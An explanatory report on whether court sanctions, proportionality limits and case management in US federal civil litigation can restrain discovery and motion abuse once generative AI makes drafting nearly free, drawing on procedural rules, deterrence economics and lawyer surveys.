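# Can sanctions, proportionality limits and case management hold up against AI-scaled discovery and motion practice?

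## What counts as discovery and motion abuse, and the tools against it

In a civil lawsuit, a court resolves a dispute between people, companies or public bodies, usually by awarding money or ordering a party to do or stop doing something. In United States federal courts, much of the work comes before trial. In discovery, each side can require the other to hand over documents, answer questions and give testimony. In motion practice, a party asks the judge for a ruling, the opponent responds, and the judge decides. Both let one person create work for others. A page of requests can send a company searching through years of email, and a motion obliges an opponent to write a response and a judge to read both.

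Courts have three main ways to restrain people who exploit this. A sanction is a penalty for misconduct in litigation, ranging from a reprimand or an award of legal fees to loss of the case. Proportionality is the rule that discovery must be worth its burden, given the stakes and needs of the case. Case management is the judge's control of the schedule, scope and sequence of a case. All three took shape when a person, usually a lawyer, had to write every paper. Generative AI can now draft one in minutes, both for lawyers and for people representing themselves. How well the tools work now depends a good deal on who has to act before each can be used, and how much of that person's time it takes.

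The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern most of this. The Supreme Court first adopted them in 1937 to secure the "just, speedy, and inexpensive" resolution of cases, and the latest amendments date from 2025 (U.S. Courts, *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*). Rules 16 and 26, the two that matter most for managing discovery, changed on December 1, 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025*, 2025). *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026) includes the amended text. Further amendments, to Rule 26 among others, went forward for approval in a September 2026 report from U.S. Courts (2026) but are not yet in force.

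### From complaint to judgment

A case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint. Under the rules in the University of Iowa's *Title II. Commencing an Action; Service of Process, Pleadings, Motions, and Orders*, the plaintiff then has 90 days to serve it, which means formally delivering it to the defendant with a summons. The defendant ordinarily has 21 days to respond with either an answer, admitting or denying the allegations, or a motion to dismiss under Rule 12. In the motion, the defendant argues that the case should end at once, for instance because the court has no jurisdiction or because the plaintiff would be entitled to nothing even if every alleged fact were true.

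If the case goes on, the sides confer to plan discovery and the judge issues a schedule. With few exceptions, neither side may seek discovery before that conference. Within 14 days after it, each side must disclose, without waiting for a request, the witnesses and documents it may rely on, a computation of its damages, and any insurance policy that might pay the judgment. Discovery follows. A party may then move for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no real dispute of fact remains. Any remaining claims go to a final pretrial conference, a trial and a judgment, though most cases settle or end on a motion well before that.

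Motions can come at any stage. Rule 7, in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, requires a motion to state its grounds and the relief it seeks, but doesn't limit how many a party may file. Rule 12 sets a partial limit, in that a party that has already moved to dismiss generally cannot move again on a defense it left out the first time. The clerk must not refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong, so the judge is usually the first person who can stop a bad filing.

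Pro se litigants, who have no lawyer, still face one obstacle, because they may file electronically only where a court order or local rule allows it. That may change. PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date* reproduces a federal notice of proposed amendments to Rules 5 and 6 on self-represented litigants' use of electronic filing. The public can comment until February 15, 2027, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Georgia's *Federal Rules Published for Public Comment through February 15, 2027* (2026).

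### What each side can demand, and who pays

The main discovery requests divide the cost differently. The University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* contains the current rules for all of them.

A deposition is live questioning of a witness under oath. The party that calls it pays for the recording, and both sides normally pay lawyers to attend, so each deposition is a significant expense for the party calling it.

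Interrogatories are written questions that the other party must answer separately, fully and under oath, normally within 30 days. The recipient has to do the work of finding the answers. It can offer its business records instead, but only if extracting the answer from them would take either side about the same amount of work.

A request for production asks for documents, electronic records or objects. The requester must describe what it wants with "reasonable particularity", but a single sentence covering every email about a product can meet that standard. The recipient must then search, read what the search finds, set aside privileged material such as confidential advice from its lawyers, and produce the rest. It normally pays for this work itself. In *Are We Insane?*, a thesis on proportionality in discovery, Judge Paul Grimm counts shifting the expense to the requester among the tools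 a judge can use, and Rule 26(c) expressly allows an order that allocates expenses.

Requests for admission ask the other party to concede that a stated fact is true or that a document is genuine. A matter counts as admitted unless the recipient answers or objects within 30 days, although a judge may later let a party withdraw an admission. A batch of 300 requests takes little effort to write but requires 300 responses. A party that wrongly refuses to admit something usually has to pay the other side's cost of proving it.

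Two smaller discovery tools have their own limits. A party that questions the opponent's expert must normally pay the expert for their time, and a physical or mental examination of a party requires a court order, which the judge grants only for good cause.

### Four kinds of abuse

The rules contain no single definition of abuse. The committee that drafted the 1983 amendments, quoted by Grimm, described two opposite ways to use discovery as a tactical weapon: overusing it, and resorting to needless defensive maneuvers or evasive responses. Baseless filings are a form of motion abuse, and both discovery and motion practice can become abusive through volume alone.

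A discovery request is excessive when it asks for more than the case can justify. A party may make one to raise the opponent's costs until settlement looks cheap, or to fish for a claim it has no evidence for. Lahav (2018), in *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse*, points out that both sides can use excessive requests to raise the other's costs. An employee who sues for discrimination can demand large amounts of company email, and the employer can demand a psychological evaluation and the employee's private correspondence.

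Obstruction is the reverse, where a party refuses requests without good reason, answers evasively, or hides evidence. After contaminated apple juice poisoned children in 1996, their lawyer learned from an anonymous voicemail that the US Army had inspected the plant months earlier and judged its sanitation inadequate. The manufacturer had not disclosed the Army's letter about the inspection. In a case against the tire maker Goodyear, the plaintiffs' lawyer settled before learning from press coverage of another trial that test results had been withheld. A party can also obstruct by producing so many documents that the important one is hard to find. Rule 34 addresses this by requiring a party to produce documents as it ordinarily keeps them or to organize them to match the requests.

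An outsider can't easily tell whether a request is excessive or the party resisting it is being obstructive. A party with something to hide will call every request a fishing expedition, so Lahav would treat parties' descriptions of each other's requests as generally unreliable. A broad request does not prove bad faith. In the litigation over General Motors' ignition switches, a plaintiffs' expert worked out why the part was faulty when the company had not, and nobody could have known beforehand that the inspection would succeed. A judge deciding whether a request is abusive often has to guess at the contents of files that only one side has seen.

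A baseless filing has no reasonable support in fact or law, but a filing can lose without being baseless. In *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989), the Supreme Court held that failing to state a valid claim does not automatically make a complaint frivolous, since the theory behind it may be "close but ultimately unavailing". AI models have added a new kind of baseless filing, which contains fabricated citations to legal authorities that do not exist.

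The rules are least suited to abuse by volume, because judges apply most of them to one paper at a time. Each of fifty motions may be arguable and each of 400 requests relevant, while the total exhausts the opponent and takes the judge away from other cases. The opponent can challenge the whole series as having an improper purpose, such as harassment, but needs evidence of what the filer intended. A few provisions do address accumulation. Rule 26(b)(2)(C) requires judges to limit discovery that is "unreasonably cumulative or duplicative", and a federal statute, section 1927, makes lawyers liable for needlessly multiplying proceedings.

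### Sanctions

Rule 11 covers complaints, motions and other papers presented to the court. Whoever signs or files one, or later argues for it, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous case for changing the law, that evidence supports its factual claims or probably will after discovery, and that its denials have a similar basis. Pro se litigants make the same certification as lawyers.

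An opponent who wants a sanction under Rule 11 must write a separate motion describing the specific misconduct, serve it on the filer, and wait 21 days. If the filer withdraws or corrects the paper within this safe harbor, the opponent cannot file the motion with the court. In a 2017 opinion, Judge David Hamilton of the federal appeals court in Chicago compared the procedure to a warning shot (Hamilton, in *Robert Riffner v. PNC Bank, National Association*). A party in that case had skipped it and relied on two threatening letters. A filer who withdraws or corrects the paper in time pays nothing under Rule 11, even though the opponent may already have paid a lawyer to answer the paper and draft the sanctions motion.

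Judges can also start the process themselves by ordering the filer to explain why the paper does not violate the rule. In that case the safe harbor does not apply, but the judge cannot impose a fine if the parties settled or the plaintiff dropped the claims before the order was issued. A judge who finds a violation may decline to punish it, and any sanction must go no further than deterrence requires. The rule took this milder form in 1993. *Report of a Survey* (Shapard, Cort and colleagues) lists the safe harbor, the judge's discretion and the exclusive focus on deterrence among that year's changes, along with the removal of discovery from the rule's scope. Rule 11 therefore does not cover discovery requests, responses, objections or motions.

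Rule 26(g) is the equivalent of Rule 11 for discovery papers. A person who signs a request, a response or an objection certifies that it has a legal basis and no improper purpose, and that it is not unduly burdensome given the needs of the case, the discovery already done, the money at stake and the importance of the issues. The 1983 committee wanted this signature to make each lawyer "stop and think". On paper, Rule 26(g) is stricter than Rule 11 because it has no safe harbor and a judge who finds an unjustified violation must impose a sanction. Its practical weakness is that judges do not normally see discovery papers until someone brings them a dispute.

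Rule 37 deals with refusals to answer discovery requests. A party that receives no answer, or an evasive one, may file a motion to compel after trying in good faith to resolve the matter with its opponent. The losing side must normally pay the other's fees for the motion unless it shows that its position was substantially justified. A party that receives excessive requests can seek a protective order under Rule 26(c), and the same fee rule applies.

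The heavier penalties in Rule 37 mostly apply only after a party disobeys an order. The judge may then treat disputed facts as established, exclude evidence, strike pleadings, hold the party in contempt, or decide the whole case against it. Some failures can be punished without an earlier order, such as missing one's own deposition or ignoring interrogatories altogether. A party that never disclosed a witness or document usually loses the right to use it. When electronic records are lost, the harshest sanctions require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records.

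These penalties can still be small next to what a party gains by hiding evidence. In the Goodyear case, the Supreme Court limited the plaintiffs' award to the fees that the misconduct had caused. Lahav considers this too little compared with what a party could lose by revealing damaging evidence.

Section 1927 comes closest to a rule against volume. A lawyer who multiplies proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously" may have to pay the excess costs and fees personally. The text, reproduced in *Fees and Costs (Section 1927)* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026), covers attorneys and others "admitted to conduct cases", which leaves out pro se litigants. Courts also have inherent power beyond the rules and the statute. The New York City Bar Association (2023) cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) for the principle that a court may award fees against a party that willfully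 disobeys an order or acts in bad faith. Lawyers also face discipline from state bar authorities, as Kifer notes in a law review article, but people without a license do not.

Courts can restrict persistent filers with a prefiling order, which forbids a named person to file without the court's permission. Federal judges can issue one at an opponent's request or on their own initiative under the All Writs Act, which gives courts general power to protect their jurisdiction. Because these orders restrict access to the courts, appeals courts require safeguards. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, required four in *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990): notice and a chance to object, an adequate record of the person's filings, findings that those filings were frivolous or harassing, and terms no broader than the problem. A prefiling order reduces the court's work but doesn't end it, because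 someone must still read each request for permission.

### Proportionality and numerical limits

Under Rule 26(b)(1), a party may obtain information that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. Six considerations decide proportionality:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount in controversy
- the parties' relative access to the information
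- the parties' resources
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues
- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

None of the proportionality factors carries a fixed weight. The committee that introduced a proportionality test in 1983 chose flexible factors over bright-line rules partly to protect cases about matters such as employment or free speech, whose importance can far exceed the money involved. It also warned against letting discovery become a "war of attrition". But as Grimm observes, the parties cannot apply such flexible factors in the abstract, so the court has to monitor the case and step in where needed.

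In an ordinary dispute, the recipient of a discovery request objects, giving specific reasons and stating whether it is withholding anything. The two sides then confer. If they still disagree, one files a motion and the judge weighs the proportionality factors. Judges must also limit disproportionate discovery even if neither side files a motion, but they have to learn of it first.

The numerical limits apply without case-by-case weighing. A party may serve 25 interrogatories, including discrete subparts, on each other party. Each side may take ten depositions, each limited to one day of seven hours. Anyone who wants more must get the other side's agreement or the judge's permission. The total number of interrogatories allowed grows with the number of parties. As the rule is worded, three plaintiffs could each send 25 questions to each of three defendants, 225 in all.

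Document requests and requests for admission have no national cap. A judge can limit either in a particular case, and a district can cap requests for admission by local rule. The gap matters because the requester's main expense is writing the requests, and AI reduces that expense. Depositions already have a limit, even though a person still has to conduct them.

### Case management

The parties have the first duty to plan discovery. Under Rule 26(f), the lawyers and any unrepresented parties must arrange a conference, try to agree on a discovery plan, and report to the judge within 14 days. The plan covers the subjects and timing of discovery, whether it should proceed in phases, how to handle electronic records, and any changes to the numerical limits. Since December 2025 it must also address how and when each side will describe the documents it withholds as privileged. Some cases are exempt,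 including suits by prisoners without a lawyer.

Rule 16 then requires the judge to issue a scheduling order, except in categories of cases that local rules exempt. The order must set deadlines for adding parties, amending pleadings, completing discovery and filing motions. It is due within 90 days after any defendant is served or 60 days after any defendant appears, whichever comes first, unless there is good cause for delay. The judge may, but need not, also narrow discovery, use a conference to eliminate frivolous claims, or require a party to request a conference before filing any discovery motion, which can replace two sets of briefs with a short conversation. If a party misses a conference, arrives unprepared or ignores the schedule, the judge can impose sanctions without waiting for the opponent to ask.

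Much of this work goes to magistrate judges, whom district judges appoint to handle pretrial matters and other tasks. Magistrate judges can issue scheduling orders where local rules authorize it, and district judges can refer discovery disputes to them. Referral spreads the work across more people, but a judicial officer still has to read each dispute.

When a litigant cannot afford the filing fee, the court itself screens the case, without waiting for the opponent to ask. Section 1915, in GovInfo's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, requires a court to dismiss a fee-waived case at any time if the claim of poverty is untrue, if the case is frivolous or malicious, if it fails to state a valid claim, or if it seeks money from a defendant who is immune. Screening the complaint before service spares the defendant any expense. The Supreme Court explained the reason for screening in *Neitzke*,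 which a later decision quotes in Alexi's *What is the test for dismissing a frivolous or malicious lawsuit?*: paying litigants generally do not bring baseless suits "because of the cost of bringing suit". Drafting is part of that cost, so cheap drafting will weaken the deterrent for litigants who pay the fee, and this statute provides no comparable screen for their cases.

### What the public record leaves out

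Court records give a lopsided picture of discovery and motion abuse. Rule 5(d)(1)(A) forbids parties to file interrogatories, document requests, requests for admission, depositions and most disclosures until someone uses them in the case or the judge orders them filed. The U.S. District Court, S.D.N.Y.'s *Discovery* (2018), a guide for people without lawyers, gives the same instruction. The parties exchange these papers directly, so a discovery request appears on the docket, the court's public list of events in a case, only when it has led to a dispute.

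A rise in motions would therefore appear quickly in public data, but a tenfold rise in document requests could go almost unnoticed if the recipients complied, settled or negotiated the requests down. Lahav attributes the long reliance on surveys of lawyers to the fact that nobody tracks how much discovery parties use.

| Tool | What sets it in motion | Whose time it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 sanction | Opponent's motion after a 21-day wait, or judge's own order | Opponent's, then judge's |
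| Rule 26(g) sanction | Motion, or judge's own initiative once the paper comes to light | Opponent's, then judge's |
| Rule 37 sanction | Usually a motion, after an attempt to agree | Both sides' and judge's |
| Section 1927 award | Motion or judge's own initiative | Opponent's and judge's |
| Prefiling order | Motion or judge's own initiative, after a record of abuse | Judge's, then court's for each new request |
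| Proportionality | Objection, then a motion if talks fail | Both sides', then judge's |
| Numerical limits | Automatic | Requester's, if it wants more |
| Rule 26(f) plan | Automatic in most cases | Both sides' |
| Rule 16 schedule | Automatic in most cases | District or magistrate judge's |
| Fee-waiver screening | Plaintiff's request to waive the fee | Court's |

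## Economic theory: what happens to deterrence when drafting is nearly free

Most of the tools against abuse take effect only after an opponent or a judge has spent time on a court paper or discovery request. Since the 1980s, economists and legal scholars have worked out how this affects the drafter's incentives. Much of their work starts from discovery, where a party pays to write its requests and its opponent pays to answer them.

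### Discovery as a way to raise an opponent's costs

Making the responding party pay for discovery mattered little while documents were hard to copy. Elliott (2018), in *How We Got Here*, traces the problem to the Xerox copier, which went on the market in 1959. Before then, a former antitrust litigator told Elliott, lawyers in even a complex case typically sent out four or five documents for copying. Until 1970 a party also had to show good cause and get the court's permission to demand documents. In *Oppenheimer Fund v. Sanders* (1978), the Supreme Court stated a presumption that the responding party pays. Judges may shift the expense to the requester, but they have no guidance on what would justify it, and Elliott finds that they almost never do. Redish and McNamara (2011), in *Back to the Future*, call the result a hidden subsidy, because the responding party funds part of its opponent's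 case.

In 1989 John Setear, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, divided the benefits of a discovery request into informational benefits, which come from what the answer reveals, and "impositional" benefits, which come from the other side's expense in answering. A party will send a request whenever the two together exceed the cost of writing it, so a request can be worth sending even if the answer is useless. The law professor Robert Bone compares the requester to a factory that pollutes too much because other people bear part of the cost.

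The impositional benefit shows up in settlements. In the standard model, which Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, applies to generative AI, a plaintiff accepts any sum above the expected judgment minus the cost of going on. A defendant pays any sum below the expected judgment plus its own cost of going on. If both sides agree on the odds, a settlement S is possible when

qJ − K₁ ≤ S ≤ qJ + K₂

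where q is the plaintiff's chance of winning, J is the judgment, and K₁ and K₂ are the remaining costs of the plaintiff and the defendant.

Suppose a plaintiff has a $100,000 claim with an even chance of success, and each side has $10,000 in remaining costs. Both sides would do better to settle for anything between $40,000 and $60,000 than to continue, and if they split the difference, the plaintiff gets $50,000. The plaintiff then sends a page of document requests that would cost the defendant $40,000 to answer. The defendant would now pay up to $100,000 to settle, so the midpoint rises to $70,000 and the plaintiff gains $20,000 without reading any documents.

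Estimates of this effect are rough. Elliott cites a 2005 study of employment discrimination claims, which concluded that an employer is better off paying at least $4,000 per claim, whatever its merit, than defending against it. A General Electric executive told a 2012 conference that avoiding discovery costs drove 90 percent of the company's settlement decisions, but large defendants have an interest in making this claim.

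The defendant in the example can retaliate. If it sends requests that cost the plaintiff $40,000, the plaintiff's minimum falls to zero and the midpoint returns to $50,000. Setear, who compared discovery to nuclear deterrence, thought the threat of retaliation would tend to fail as a restraint, according to a Manhattan Institute account of the conference where he presented the argument. The threat is weakest when one side has few records to search, as when an individual sues a company. Wagener argues in *Modeling the Effect of One-Way Fee Shifting on Discovery Abuse* that it often disappears in private antitrust cases too, because a defendant that runs up the plaintiff's legal fees has to pay them if the plaintiff wins.

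The model explains why parties can benefit from abusing discovery, but not how often they do it. Judge Jack Weinstein told the same conference that, in his experience, parties did not abuse discovery much. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who developed Setear's argument, asserted that trial judges had little control over discovery. Lahav points out that Easterbrook had no data for this, though the Supreme Court relied on his assertion in 2007 when it made complaints harder to sustain.

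Easterbrook also thought the practice was characteristic of high-stakes cases between well-funded opponents. The price of drafting was never much of an obstacle there, because a party that stands to gain $20,000 from a page of requests will pay a lawyer $2,000 to write it. Cheap drafting should matter more in small cases, where $2,000 could exceed the gain.

### The deterrence condition

The same reasoning applies to motions and complaints. A person who cares only about money will file an abusive paper when

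b > c + p × s

where b is the benefit to the filer, c is the cost of drafting, p is the chance of a penalty, and s is the size of the penalty. The right-hand side is a threshold: the filing must be worth more than this to its author. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Situation | c | p | s | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer drafts the paper | $2,000 | 2% | $5,000 | $2,100 |
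| AI drafts it | $5 | 2% | $5,000 | $105 |
| Filings rise tenfold, but courts examine only as many as before | $5 | 0.2% | $5,000 | $15 |

In the first row, the threat of a penalty contributes only $100 of the $2,100, and drafting cost contributes the other $2,000. If real figures are similar, sanctions could look effective for decades even though most of the deterrence comes from the price of a lawyer's time.

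The last row adds congestion. If a court can examine only a fixed number of papers, it will catch a smaller share as the total grows, so each additional filing slightly lowers the others' risk of being caught. This lowers the threshold again and encourages more filings.

The number of filings a lower threshold adds depends on how many people stand to gain between $15 and $2,100 from filing, which nobody has measured. A 400-fold fall in drafting cost could therefore produce a much smaller increase in court activity, which has so far grown roughly two- to threefold.

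Some deterrents also stay the same. The fee to file a federal civil case is $405, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). With that fee included, the threshold for a complaint in the example falls from $2,505 to $510, or roughly fivefold. A discovery request or an ordinary motion carries no such fee, so its threshold falls twentyfold. Litigants still have to spend time on conferences and hearings, and many people find lawsuits unpleasant.

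### Why larger penalties are a poor substitute

Courts could try to restore the old threshold by raising the penalty, s. With drafting at $5, s would have to be $2,095 divided by p, the chance of punishment. That is about $105,000 if p is 2 percent and about $1.05 million if p is 0.2 percent.

Existing law makes penalties like these unlikely. If answering a baseless motion costs $5,000, a fee award is about $5,000. Rule 11 could allow more, but a judge is very unlikely to fine someone a million dollars over a motion worth $2,100 to its author.

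Raising a fine above what a person can pay does not increase deterrence. If a court can collect only $3,000 from a litigant, the threat of a fine adds at most $60 to the threshold for filing when the chance of a sanction is 2 percent, and $6 when it is 0.2 percent. To deter such a person, a court has to use something other than money. It can dismiss the case, which removes the benefit of filing, or issue a prefiling order, which makes the next filing harder.

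Large penalties also deter honest filers. Easterbrook argued that when legitimate requests look the same as requests meant to impose costs on the opponent, "the threat of sanctions is hollow". If a judge can't tell them apart, raising the penalty discourages both. An honest filer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistaken $1.05 million penalty faces an expected cost of about $1,050, which is enough to deter many small but valid claims.

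The alternative is to raise p. With the penalty at $5,000, courts would have to punish about 42 percent of abusive filings to restore the $2,100 threshold. That means 21 times as many penalties as before even if the volume of abuse returned to its old level, and about 210 times as many if it stayed ten times higher. This is conceivable only for misconduct that is very easy to detect. Fabricated citations may qualify, since anyone can look up whether a case exists, but a long motion with real citations and a weak argument does not, because someone has to read it.

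Rule 11's safe harbor reduces the expected penalty further. A filer who withdrew a paper used to lose the $2,000 spent drafting it, but one who used AI loses $5 and can try a slightly different motion the next day.

### Cost as a filter

If sanctions added so little to the threshold, something else must have limited demand. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel 2025) argues that courts relied on the cost and difficulty of litigation. Before paying a lawyer an average of $292 an hour, people must recognize a misfortune as a legal wrong, identify who is responsible, and work out what to claim. Most never get that far. Arbel cites an estimate of about 120 million unresolved legal problems a year in the United States.

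These barriers keep out bad claims as well as many good ones. Arbel gives the example of companies that buy old consumer debts in bulk. These companies have a reputation for abusive suits, but the trouble of suing deters them from pursuing debts below $500, and often below $1,000.

When caseloads have grown, judges and legislatures have tended to make suing harder. Arbel compares them to a thermostat that switches on when a room gets too warm. After a surge in prisoner lawsuits in the early 1990s, Congress required prisoners to complete the prison's own complaint process before suing. In *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court required complaints to contain enough facts to make a claim plausible, largely because of worries about discovery costs.

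Arbel describes the plausibility requirement as a form of "proof of work", a term from cryptocurrency, where computers must solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation before others will trust them to validate transactions. People know more about the strength of their own cases than a judge does at the start. Suppose two people have $20,000 claims, one with a 60 percent chance of winning and the other with a 5 percent chance, so that their claims are worth $12,000 and $1,000. If a satisfactory complaint costs $2,000 to prepare, only the person with the strong claim will file, and the judge learns something about the claim's strength from the filing. If it costs $5, both will file, and the judge learns almost nothing.

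The filter was always crude, because it also kept out people with strong claims who didn't have $2,000. Arbel worries that AI removes the useful part of it, because a model can turn a vague grievance into an organized complaint with plausible facts, some of which may be false. Raising the standard again would mean demanding more text, which AI can easily produce. Word limits don't help much either, since AI is good at shortening documents. Courts would then have to use cruder measures, such as higher fees or narrower legal rights, and people with valid claims who finally got into court would have less to win there.

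This diagnosis fits the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Neitzke* but is less certain as a forecast. Arbel considers a doubling of litigation "not implausible" but does not claim to know what share of the new cases would be abusive.

### Answering and judging also have costs

A filing creates at least three separate costs, for the party that drafts it, the party that answers it and the judge who decides it. The worked example changed only the drafting cost. AI can also reduce the other two, and the result depends heavily on how far each cost falls.

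Thompson examines this with an older model of frivolous suits, in which the defendant cannot tell whether a claim has merit. The plaintiff knows it has none and will drop it if the defendant fights, so the plaintiff can profit only from a settlement. The defendant will pay anything up to the cost of a defense, so a frivolous suit is worthwhile if filing costs less than defending. Thompson concludes that such suits will increase if filing costs fall faster than defense costs, and decrease if defense costs fall faster.

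Suppose AI cuts the cost of filing a suit from $2,000 to $5 and halves the cost of defending one. Large nuisance suits then become less profitable, while small ones become profitable for the first time. For a defendant whose defense would have cost $10,000, the cost falls to $5,000, so the most a frivolous plaintiff can clear drops from $8,000 to $4,995. A defendant whose defense would have cost $1,500 was previously safe, because filing cost more than any settlement could bring in. With that defense now costing $750, the plaintiff can clear up to $745.

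Cheaper discovery responses may lead parties to request more. If AI reduced the cost of the $40,000 document search to $10,000, the plaintiff's gain in settlement would shrink from $20,000 to $5,000, but the plaintiff could restore it by asking for four times as much. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, expect this kind of arms race because success in litigation depends on doing better than the opponent. The responding side can also escalate by producing too many documents, which forces the requester to read them all. Proportionality limits might not prevent this, since a judge who would refuse a $40,000 search may well approve the same search at $10,000.

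Curl and colleagues cite the spread of digital documents as a precedent. Computers made searching easier, yet Fortune 200 companies' self-reported average costs for major litigation rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence cannot isolate the effect of digitization.

There is also reason to expect answering costs to fall more slowly than drafting costs. A careless party can send a request without checking it, but the recipient has to get the search and the privilege review right. AI is not yet dependable enough to do all of that work alone, though even an unreliable model can write a motion that somebody has to answer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) cites an October 2026 evaluation in which the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark of demanding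 legal work.

Judging may be the hardest work in litigation to reduce. When AI-written stories flooded the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* in February 2023, it temporarily stopped taking submissions. Shah and Levy contrast a magazine, which can stop submissions or hire editors, with federal courts, which cannot simply decline cases and can gain permanent judgeships only through Congress. AI could expand judges' capacity somewhat by helping them summarize and search filings. Curl and colleagues still regard human decision-making as the final bottleneck, because a judge can delegate only so much and still be the one who decides.

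Economists have built similar models of scientific publishing, where the effort of writing has also fallen faster than the effort of checking. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), readers can ignore a paper, spend resources verifying it, or trust it unchecked. As papers multiply, verification takes more resources, and AI reviewers are of limited help because they can share the errors of the AI that wrote the papers. Courts could have the same problem if similar models drafted motions and summarized them for judges. The parallel is imperfect because a judge has to rule on a motion and can't simply ignore it, and because the opposing party has a strong incentive to point out mistakes.

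### Valid claims and reputations

A lower threshold also admits people whom the old one wrongly excluded. A tenant who is undeniably owed an $800 deposit would not pay a lawyer $2,000 to recover it, but can sue when drafting is cheap. The threshold depends on what a filing is worth to the filer, which is a poor guide to its merit, so a rise in filings is not in itself evidence of abuse. *The Cost of Justice at the Dawn of AI* (Abramowicz, 2024) suggests that courts could let more cases reach a verdict as legal services become cheaper, because many decisions to end a case early already involve an implicit judgment about cost.

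Reputation gives lawyers another reason for restraint. A lawyer who appears before the same judges every month loses credibility by filing nonsense, and may lose clients or a license. If that loss is worth $3,000, the lawyer's threshold in the worked example falls 39 percent when AI does the drafting, from $5,100 to $3,105. The drop is 95 percent for someone who expects never to return to court and so has little reputation to lose. This difference matters because Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that complaints with signs of AI drafting came disproportionately from apparent first-time filers.

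Reputation is a limited deterrent even among lawyers. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns more from a longer dispute, as Bone notes, and clients often can't tell which work was necessary. Judges rarely see discovery requests, so lawyers can send excessive ones for years without damaging their standing in court.

### Predictions for each tool

Arbel says the general argument should be considered disproven if AI has had no practically meaningful effect on litigation within five to eight years. The deterrence condition also allows narrower predictions about each tool.

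Courts could impose more sanctions while punishing a smaller share of abusive filings, so the number of sanctions would reveal little about deterrence. Sanctions should fall mostly on misconduct that is easy to detect, such as fabricated citations. They should also change lawyers' behavior more than that of litigants with no assets or license at risk. If small fines deter pro se litigants as reliably as they deter lawyers, embarrassment or fear of the court matters more than the model assumes.

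Numerical limits should hold up better than flexible standards. Parties would send the full 25 interrogatories more often, but the number of document requests and requests for admission, which are uncapped, would grow faster. Motions to exceed the caps should also become more common, since AI can write them.

For proportionality, the useful comparison is between the cost of reviewing one document and total spending on discovery. If Curl and colleagues are right about the arms race, the cost per document will fall much faster than total spending. If total spending fell just as fast, that would be evidence against them.

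When a judge requires a conference before any discovery motion, both sides must spend human time that AI does little to reduce. The number of discovery motions should therefore grow more slowly in that judge's cases than in similar cases without the requirement. Where judges' time is the bottleneck, waits for rulings should get longer even if the average motion becomes easier to decide.

Prefiling orders should reduce filings by the people they name but have little effect on the total if most of the growth comes from newcomers. Because the filing fee applies to complaints but not to most later papers, the number of motions per case should rise faster than the number of cases. The exception is litigants who obtain a fee waiver, who now pay almost nothing to start a case.

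## Surveys of lawyers and judges on how common abuse is

The committee that drafts the federal civil rules has relied heavily on asking lawyers and judges how common abuse is. In 2009 it received two large surveys of lawyers that seemed to contradict each other.

The American Bar Association Section of Litigation's *Member Survey on Civil Practice* (2009) asked member litigators about litigation in general. Of those who replied, 82 percent said discovery is too expensive and 51 percent said it is commonly abused. Sixty-six percent reported abuse of electronic discovery, which covers emails, databases and other digital records. Eighty-three percent believed that the cost of litigation forces parties to settle cases that should not settle on their merits.

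Lee and Willging (2009), in *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, asked each lawyer about one specific case instead. They worked for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, and sampled lawyers from civil cases that had closed in the last quarter of 2008. Fifty-seven percent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 67 percent of defendants' lawyers said discovery had produced just the right amount of information. Most of the others wanted more. Over half of each group thought the cost was right for what their client had at stake, and about a quarter thought it was too high.

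| | ABA Section of Litigation | Lee and Willging |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Litigation in general | One recently closed case |
| Lawyers contacted | Over 31,000 | 5,685 |
| Replies | About 3,300 (11%) | 2,690 (47%) |
| Discovery's share of litigation costs, median | 70%, in cases without a trial | 20% for plaintiffs, 27% for defendants |
| What that share should be, median | 50% | 33% (plaintiffs' lawyers), 40% (defendants' lawyers) |

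Lawyers in the ABA survey thought discovery took up too much of the budget, but those in the closed-case survey reported spending a smaller share on it than they considered proper.

### Typical cases and very expensive ones

The median case in the closed-case survey was fairly cheap. In cases with any discovery, plaintiffs' lawyers reported a median total cost of $15,000, including fees, and defendants' lawyers reported $20,000. Median discovery spending was 1.6 percent of the stakes for plaintiffs and 3.3 percent for defendants. Lee and Willging measured the stakes as the gap between the best and worst likely outcomes for the client.

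One defendant in twenty had total costs above $300,000, and among defendants that both requested and produced electronic records, one in twenty spent more than about $990,000. Discovery alone cost more than 30.5 percent of the stakes for one defendant in twenty, and more than 25 percent for one plaintiff in twenty. If the sample was representative, defendants' discovery costs exceeded 30.5 percent of the stakes in roughly 750 of the cases that closed that quarter. Heavy spending doesn't prove abuse, because some cases need a lot of discovery. But abuse severe enough to distort a settlement would probably be concentrated in these expensive cases, which a median doesn't reflect.

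Lee and Willging compare these results with those of a similar closed-case survey the Center ran in 1997. In the 1997 survey, the median ratio of discovery costs to stakes was 3 percent for both sides, and the 95th percentile was 32 percent. After adjusting for inflation, defendants' median total cost barely changed between the two surveys, but their 95th percentile rose by half, so defense costs grew most in the most expensive cases. Lee and Willging warn, however, that two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

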